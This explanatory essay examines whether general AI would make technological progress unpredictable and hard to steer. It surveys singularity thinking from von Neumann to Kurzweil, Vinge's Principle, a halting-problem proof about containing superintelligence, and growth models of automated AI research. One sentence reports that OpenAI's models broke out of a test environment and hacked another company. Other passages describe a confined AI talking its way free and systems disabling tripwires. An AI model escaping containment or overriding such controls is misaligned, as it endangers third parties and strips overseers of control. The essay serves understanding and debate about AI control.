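# Would general AI make technological development unpredictable and hard to control?

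## What the claim says and where it came from

Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and, more recently, heads of AI companies have argued that technological change is heading for a point after which people can no longer foresee or control it. Futurist writers call this point the *technological singularity*. Most of them expect machines with general intelligence to bring it about, because such machines could take over invention. For decades the idea appeared mainly in speculative essays and science fiction. In 2026, the chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each said publicly that the singularity had begun.

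### Prediction and steering

*General AI* means an AI system that can do most intellectual work, including scientific and engineering research, at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A *technological trajectory* is the course technology takes, meaning which technologies appear, in what order and how fast.

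*Prediction* means foreseeing the course of technological development well enough to prepare for it. A forecaster can predict broad trends, such as how much computing power a dollar will buy in ten years, or details, such as a particular invention and how it works. It is possible to get the trends right without foreseeing any of the inventions. *Steering* is the ability of people and institutions to deliberately speed up, slow down, redirect or forgo a technology.

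In ordinary life, prediction and control can each exist without the other. Astronomers can predict the time of a solar eclipse decades ahead, but nobody can delay it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold night that no one forecast, because it switches the heating on whenever the room falls below that temperature. This works only if the boiler can heat the room faster than the room loses heat.

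Governments steer technology in two ways. They can foresee a hazard and legislate before the product exists, or they can wait for the harm to appear and then correct it. Unpredictable development makes it hard to legislate in advance, and rapid development leaves too little time to correct harms. The claim about general AI therefore has two parts, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

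### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set their reasoning out step by step. A fair reconstruction takes five premises.

| | Premise | Bears on | Examined under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General AI can do research, including research on AI. | Both, through speed | Measurements of AI systems doing AI research |
| 2 | The results of that research speed up AI research itself. | Both, through speed | Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research; Measurements of AI systems doing AI research |
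| 3 | Faster progress in AI speeds up other technology. | Both, through speed | Scenario studies of faster technology and weaker steering |
| 4 | People cannot foresee in detail what inventors more capable than themselves will produce. | Prediction | Arguments that a smarter inventor cannot be predicted; Forecasts of AI progress and surveys of experts |
| 5 | Slow institutions, rivalry and lost expertise keep people from steering at that speed. | Steering | Scenario studies of faster technology and weaker steering; The historical record of predicting and steering technology; Attempts to slow or steer AI development |

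By definition, general AI can do research. It is unclear when an actual system will meet that definition, and which parts of research will take AI longest to master. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a partial answer in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), he described most AI research as unglamorous engineering (scaling, debugging, adjusting parameters) that AI models already do well. He acknowledged that no AI system had yet produced a shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

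Whether the results then speed up AI research depends on which feedback loops AI can close. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest lag because it only requires training a new model, while the production loop requires building new factories. Forethought expects automation to reach software first and chip production last. An *intelligence explosion*, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, might run on software alone or need all three loops.

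General AI matches skilled people, but the premise about unforeseeable inventions concerns inventors who surpass them. The argument therefore also needs the feedback to keep improving AI past the human level. Someone who expects AI to reach that level and stay near it can accept that AI will do a great deal of research and still reject the conclusion about prediction.

Physical processes limit how fast other technologies can develop. A program that writes better programs does not by itself shorten a clinical trial or make concrete set faster, so AI could accelerate while medicine and construction advanced at roughly their old pace.

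Faster development alone reduces our ability to control technology more than our ability to predict it. A quantity that doubles every year is as easy to extrapolate as one that doubles every decade, if the forecaster knows the rate. But mistakes about the rate matter more when growth is fast. If a forecaster can't tell whether a technology's performance doubles every ten years or every five, it will have improved after three years by a factor of about 1.2 or about 1.5, and a plan made for one case will roughly work in the other. If the doubling time is either twelve months or six, the factor over the same period is 8 or 64.

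The obstacles to steering differ in kind and call for different evidence. Legislatures and regulators take years to make decisions. Firms and states that fear a rival will not stop unless their rivals do. People who no longer do the research may lose the skill to judge it. Clark raised a version of this worry, saying that if AI systems begin to shape the research agenda for their own training, humans may lack the instincts to assess the consequences. He also calculated how errors could compound in alignment techniques, the methods developers use to try to make AI behave as they intend. A technique that is 99.9% accurate in each generation of self-improving systems falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500, as The Decoder reported. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate independently and that nobody repairs them. It illustrates how control could erode but doesn't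 estimate how likely that is.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The worry about controlling technology is older than the worry about intelligent machines. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who had worked on early computers and nuclear weapons, traced what he called a maturing crisis to the size of the earth. He argued that industry had supplied ever cheaper energy, easier controls and faster communications. Because human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, people had used the extra speed to carry out larger operations in the same time, over wider territory. That expansion had absorbed the tensions that technology created, and by the 1950s it was running out of room.

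Von Neumann found the clearest signs in weapons. He feared that a minor nuclear invention could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. In that case, the thermostat's condition would fail even without AI. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought governments could not escape the problem by suppressing particular technologies, because technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that only a halt to all technological progress would work in the long run.

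The first recorded use of the word "singularity" for this idea is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so it is uncertain which of the two men chose the word. Both were mathematicians, and in complex analysis an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. That image fits unpredictability better than a curve that rises to infinity, but Ulam did not say whether he meant the technical sense.

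Ulam also judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War "amazingly correct". But von Neumann's expectation of another calamity almost immediately after the war proved wrong.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced intelligent machines into the claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

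Good answered an objection relevant to the gap between general AI and superintelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with merely human intelligence would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure, although much depends on it.

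His paper addresses both halves of the claim but settles neither. He expected his own theory of the brain to partly explain the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine, but ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" On control, he offered only the proviso about docility. The paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though when Good estimated the machine's value he conceded that "the sign is uncertain".

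Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, contains the statement that most later authors cite. It describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The first phrase is about prediction and the second is about control, but Vinge moved between them without noting the difference.

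Vinge gave separate reasons for expecting a loss of control, most of them based on rivalry. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge answered that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers (a year of its thought would take about half a minute of their time) would eventually devise advice that set it free. He added that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted competitors, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models.

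Yet Vinge thought people could still have some influence over the outcome. He wrote that they set the initial conditions, and that small things can trigger the largest avalanche. But it may not be clear, he added, "what the right guiding nudge really is". At this point in his argument, people lose the ability to steer because they can't predict the effects of their choices.

Vinge was willing to forecast when the singularity would happen, but not what it would bring. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has four years left. He also wrote that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Vinge quoted an earlier forecast by Good, who thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent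 machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. Good was wrong.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil took the forecasting much further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he extrapolated the exponential growth of information technology to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. By then, "singularity" could mean a date predicted by extending a smooth trend, as well as the point past which trends are no longer useful for prediction.

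### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this confusion in an essay for the institute's blog. He identified three schools of thought that use the word "singularity" and distinguished a core claim from a strong claim in each.

- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school. Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little of it. In the strong form, change follows smooth and typically exponential curves, from which a forecaster can date new technologies with fair precision.
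- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and smarter minds will make a future that is different in kind. In the strong form, only someone at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do, and the future after its arrival is therefore "absolutely unpredictable".
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

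Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecaster contradicts the event-horizon school by claiming to know what a world of superhuman minds will be like. He also contradicts the explosion school by assuming that chips will keep improving at the old pace even after their designers think at the speed of transistors.

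A steady trend therefore favours the school of thought about "the singularity" on which the future is most predictable. It doesn't show what will happen once AI surpasses people, which is when the other two schools expect the break. Anyone who cites a straight line on a chart as a sign that the future will soon become unpredictable needs a further argument.

None of the three schools makes a claim about whether people could steer technological development. People might be unable to foresee its details and still be able to halt it, and whoever started an intelligence explosion could, in principle, control it. The view that people would lose control comes from von Neumann's argument about the time for countermeasures and Vinge's argument about rivalry, neither of which depends on a strong claim about prediction.

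### The word in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control fully. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), explaining the same remark, defined it as the point where progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it reliably.

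Altman's own usage is milder than either gloss. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he had already written that humanity was past the "event horizon", and he expected a gradual transformation as AI took on more research and coding. He told the podcast that the result would be "hugely positive". Khaleej Times cautioned that the remark was not a claim that OpenAI had built general AI or a system that could improve itself without end. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was reportedly more tentative, saying on a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

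Clark went furthest, in the Per Jacobsson Lecture he gave in October 2026 at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quoted him as saying that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun" and that "The singularity is here." He described a feedback loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow better AI. In Yudkowsky's terms, that is the core claim of the explosion school. Clark also gave a rough forecast, an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the United States' annual output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from just under $31 trillion now.

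He did not mean that AI systems already build their successors without help. In May he had estimated a 30% chance that a system could do this by 2027 and a roughly 60% chance by the end of 2028. Days before the lecture, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reported that he now thought 2027 was the most likely year.

Clark did not treat control as lost, either. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relayed a Reuters account of the lecture, explained his "singularity" as AI development that outpaces human control. According to the same account, he asked the assembled finance officials for international cooperation on "unusual and serious rules" and warned that the time they had to act was shrinking.

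## Arguments that a smarter inventor cannot be predicted

An economist can forecast a total, such as Jack Clark's figure for American output in 2030, without knowing which inventions will produce it. Forecasting the inventions themselves is harder. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to prove, by reasoning alone, that nobody could do it. The oldest of these arguments is about human scientists.

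### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict its course. According to the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote in his preface that the book's main arguments, which he had developed by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

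Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

Few people would deny that knowledge shapes history, so the argument depends on whether the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. The main reason to think it is unpredictable is that describing a discovery completely amounts to making it. Anyone who had explained in 1900 how a laser works would have invented it then, not predicted a future discovery.

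This reasoning applies only to predicting discoveries in full detail, so vaguer forecasts are still possible. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing before the end of the decade, though engineers had not yet designed the landing craft. He could name the result in advance because the physics allowed it and the government was willing to pay for it.

It also allows forecasts of rates. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in them. An essay on Mises Wire, a site run by the free-market Mises Institute, mentions the defence that Marx made no unconditional predictions and only pointed to tendencies, which were not inevitable. Many technology forecasters could use the same defence. Someone who expects computing to get cheaper for as long as engineers can keep shrinking transistors, for example, is making a conditional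 claim. Popper accepted that trends exist, but he denied that they are laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

Popper's argument does not depend on how intelligent the inventor is. People in 1900 could not have described a laser, but they were no less clever than the people who later built one. The argument also applies to AI forecasters, because an AI system could not list the discoveries it will make next year without making them first.

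General AI would still make the limit matter more. Much of the technology people will use in ten years already exists in some laboratory, where a planner can find out about it. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade would bring as many discoveries as a century does at today's pace. Planning for 2036 would then be about as hard as planning for 2026 would have been in 1926.

### The stronger chess player

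Vinge's argument, unlike Popper's, depends on a difference in ability. He first met the problem when he tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, as he recalled in a passage that opens *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In 1993, Vinge reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were running into "an opaque wall across the future".

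Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the idea more exactly, saying that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance.

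They could be fairly confident about the results of its games, however. Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 to about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 99 points. A spectator who knows only the ratings can predict this without having any idea how the stronger player will open, which at the start of the game means choosing among 20 legal moves.

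The spectator's uncertainty about the moves differs from uncertainty about a random process. Arbital illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer therefore has the same expectations of both players on any single turn. But if RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, it is probably a blunder. If Deep Blue does, it has probably found something good that the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose sooner.

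Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he could do so even if the friend lived in a different part of town. A reader commented on the essay that this is not strange, because every control system works the same way. With a thermostat, for example, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

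### Why the forecaster must know the goal

Yudkowsky's prediction about the airport depends on the driver wanting to get there and being able to. The chess prediction also depends on both desire and ability, but the rating measures only ability. If a player with an 800-point lead has secretly decided to lose, the expected score is close to 0 instead of 0.99, and a spectator couldn't tell from the ratings. Mistakes about what an agent wants are more serious when the agent is more capable, because it is more likely to achieve its actual goal.

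The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. Developers train today's AI systems on examples and rewards instead of writing goals into them, so they have to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

Even people who choose a superintelligence's goal and know its exact wording can fail to predict what it will do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) retells an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence told to maximise happiness in the world might find it most efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

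Predicting that an AI will succeed is also less informative in technology than in chess. A chess game has three possible results, so "the stronger player will win" describes the outcome almost completely. A health ministry could use the prediction that an AI will find a cure for a disease, but it would not know which drug that will be, what side effects the drug will have, or what else the same technique could make. Similarly, knowing that a company has directed its AI systems to develop profitable products hardly narrows down which products will appear or in what order.

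People may be able to predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its goals. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They could guess from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power is for. Many goals require energy and materials, so a capable agent will probably acquire them. This gives people a reason to watch for competition over resources, but it doesn't let them predict what the agent will build.

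### How far the principle reaches

Vinge's Principle has exceptions. An ordinary adult can learn to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, and no intelligence could then surprise that person with a better move. The domain also limits the ways a smarter system can surprise people. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. How much an AI system could surprise people therefore depends partly on how many ways of acting they give it. A system that can only propose designs for engineers to examine has fewer ways of acting than a system that can order parts and run its own factory.

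The principle also seems to require an agent that surpasses people, whereas general AI only has to match them. But *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes an Arbital passage on systems that search a part of the solution space where people have difficulty. Such a system could produce strategies that nobody foresaw even if it were less competent than a person overall. Unpredictable inventions might therefore appear before superintelligence, although people would probably find them easier to understand afterwards than a superintelligence's inventions.

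A reader of Arbital raised a different objection. Deep Blue is a program, so a person with enough paper could work out its exact moves by hand. This would take far too long to be useful in a game, and Arbital's claim already allows for the objection, because it is only that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid". People can often use machines to predict what an AI system will do. For example, a laboratory can run a copy of the system on a task and see what it does before letting the original act, even if nobody on the staff could have done the task.

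Such a test predicts behaviour only in the situations it covers. If the task is to invent something, the copy makes the invention during the test. The laboratory has not foreseen the invention but can examine it before anyone uses it, which helps with steering. A developer who cannot predict a system's actions can still choose between designs. Deep Blue's programmers decided that it should try to win, and they could check how it evaluated positions without knowing which moves it would make.

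### Proofs from computer science

Some authors have made the stronger claim that the behaviour of advanced AI is mathematically unpredictable. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

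This is Vinge's argument in the form of a proof, and it has the same exceptions. For example, a person can predict a system by running a copy of it without becoming as smart as the system. The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, and he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He mentions theorems about what computers can decide, but his proof doesn't use them.

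Alfonseca and colleagues do use such a theorem. Their 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* builds on the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can solve it for every program.

A common proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists, a program that can correctly report whether any program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

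Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm. They describe a program that first runs another program, T, in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone. If T stops, the program then runs a routine that harms people. It therefore harms people if and only if T stops. Anyone with a procedure that could always tell whether a program will harm people could use it on this program to find out whether any given T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

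They then argue that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program, with the state of the world as input. On that assumption, they conclude that nobody can be sure of containing it, where containing means blocking its harmful actions and allowing all others.

The theorem about harm is sound, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any attempt to solve the halting problem must fail on infinitely many programs, but an algorithm may still give correct answers for some. For example, a checker can establish, by reading a program that repeats a step exactly a hundred times and then ends, that it will stop.

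Engineers can therefore write programs in a form that a checker can handle, and refuse to run any others. The checker would label each program "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell", and the engineers would run only the "safe" ones, even though this would block many harmless programs. The proof doesn't rule this out, because its definition of containment requires allowing every harmless action, which a cautious engineer doesn't need to do.

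Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs and has been used for tasks such as train scheduling. But they argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, because these need powerful sensors and unrestricted programs.

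That may be true, but it is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem. People can still write checkable programs in a language that allows uncheckable ones. They might also get much of the benefit of a powerful system by verifying what it produces, such as a bridge design, a proof or a piece of software, instead of the system itself. How far this could go is uncertain. Nobody has written a definition of harm to humans that a checker could apply, and the proof assumes that someone could.

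An example from the paper itself shows that particular cases can still be proved even when a general method is impossible. A *busy beaver* is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 programs with five states (a measure of size) never stop, so nobody knew whether the best five-state program found so far, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the true busy beaver. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that it was.

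The theorem would also hold even if AI never advanced further. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety. A superintelligence could not solve the halting problem either. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that an inventor becomes less predictable by becoming smarter, though it does show that nobody can promise a perfect test for every future system.

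Their result also concerns only one way of keeping control, predicting harm before a program runs. The methods they list include tripwires, which respond to events as they happen and shut a system down when it becomes dangerous. A tripwire works if it shuts the system down before the harm occurs. That depends on how quickly the system can act and whether it can disable the tripwire, neither of which follows from the halting problem.

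### What people could still predict

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen sent comments, and an open debate followed on an email list (Hanson, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In that debate, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge made a milder claim than he had five years earlier. He said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and that this did not restrict what the world afterwards might be like. He added that he enjoyed speculating about that world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

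Hal Finney, another participant, questioned the popular claim that people would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand people. He argued that insects do predict some human behaviour, at the level that matters to them. A butterfly that avoids large animals will escape some of the people who try to catch it, and cockroaches thrive in human houses. People might likewise predict enough of a superhuman agent's behaviour to survive. Finney's analogy is only partly reassuring, because insects had millions of years to adapt to living among large animals, and a great many died in the process.

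Yampolskiy's review includes an argument by the physicist Michael Nielsen that people can at least rule out some possibilities, even in a world that AI dominates. Chemists, for example, know enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. Such exclusions are reliable where the science is mature, but much less so in areas such as human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence one another.

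Physics also limits what any agent can foresee. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated that when a pinball bounces between disks, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Nobody can measure the starting position more finely than the width of an atom, so even a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path beyond that point. A superintelligent planner would face similar limits wherever small differences grow this quickly, and would have to correct its plans as it went along.

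Bostrom thought that people could predict a good deal from an agent's goals. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he suggested that if several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that superintelligent agents would have the technology to make the world match their values, so a forecaster who knew those values could say roughly how the world would end up. He proposed listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and treating each as one possible future. This applies the airport argument to a whole civilisation. It works only if the developers succeed in giving the system the values they intended, so predicting the outcome this way depends on being able to control the system.

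Totals and averages can also stay predictable when the details do not. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose exact behaviour nobody can know without running them step by step. For some of these systems, they found a coarser description that correctly predicts the large-scale behaviour. Vinge relied on this kind of regularity when he dated the singularity largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware. The arguments about unpredictable minds do not establish whether such a trend would continue after general AI arrives, because that depends on growth rates.

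A reliable trend would help people prepare for only some things. A government that expected ten times as many new drugs could train more inspectors and expand capacity for clinical trials. But von Neumann worried about a single decisive weapon, and a forecast of the number of inventions would not help people tell whether one of them will be such a weapon.

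## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up, continue at a steady rate or slow down. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but later improvements usually take more work to find than earlier ones, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Economists built models of this kind of process to explain how research makes economies more productive, and several groups now apply them to AI.

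### From Good's argument to an equation

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a series of steps from machines as intelligent as people to superintelligence. He acknowledged that a disaster or a deliberate decision could stop the process.

The step to superintelligence relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of systems is 10% better than the one that designed it, then after 50 generations the systems are more than 100 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle.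 Philosophical argument alone can't settle which of these series AI research resembles, or how long a generation takes.

Growth models turn that question into one about measurable quantities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The equation is

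dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A improves.
- **E** is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people and AI systems do at a given time.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
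- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

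dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Whether A's growth rate rises or falls therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. As A increases, its percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and gradually falls if r is below 1.

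This derivation works best when "better software" means software that needs less computing power to run. If progress instead makes each system more capable, modellers have to decide how many ordinary researchers one more capable researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would do little for research.

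### Estimates from past progress

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared the growth in software efficiency with the growth in the number of published papers in each field, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold.

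These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown. Paper counts are also a weak measure. For instance, language models commonly use "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models.

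Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one. They took 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from an estimate of how quickly software improvements currently reduce the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. The growth rate passes ten times its starting value within nine doublings:

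4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After those 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI takes over from human researchers. The research workforce might grow enormously at that point. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced on average about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands.

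The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also provides little information about how fast research would progress. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so under the equation an infinite workforce would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists originally used the model for economies in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year.

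### How much one parameter matters

The table shows how much the pace depends on r. Only λ varies between rows. The first doubling time (4.5 months) and β (1.01) stay at Chan and colleagues' values. Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512.

| λ | r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | about 16 days | about 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1 | 4.5 months | about 40 months |
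| 0.73 | 0.727 | about 21 months | about 8 years |

The bottom row uses the low end of one of the 90% intervals, so the data do not rule it out. On the slowest path, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law on advanced AI would finish before the nine doublings were over, but on the fastest path it would finish more than a year after them.

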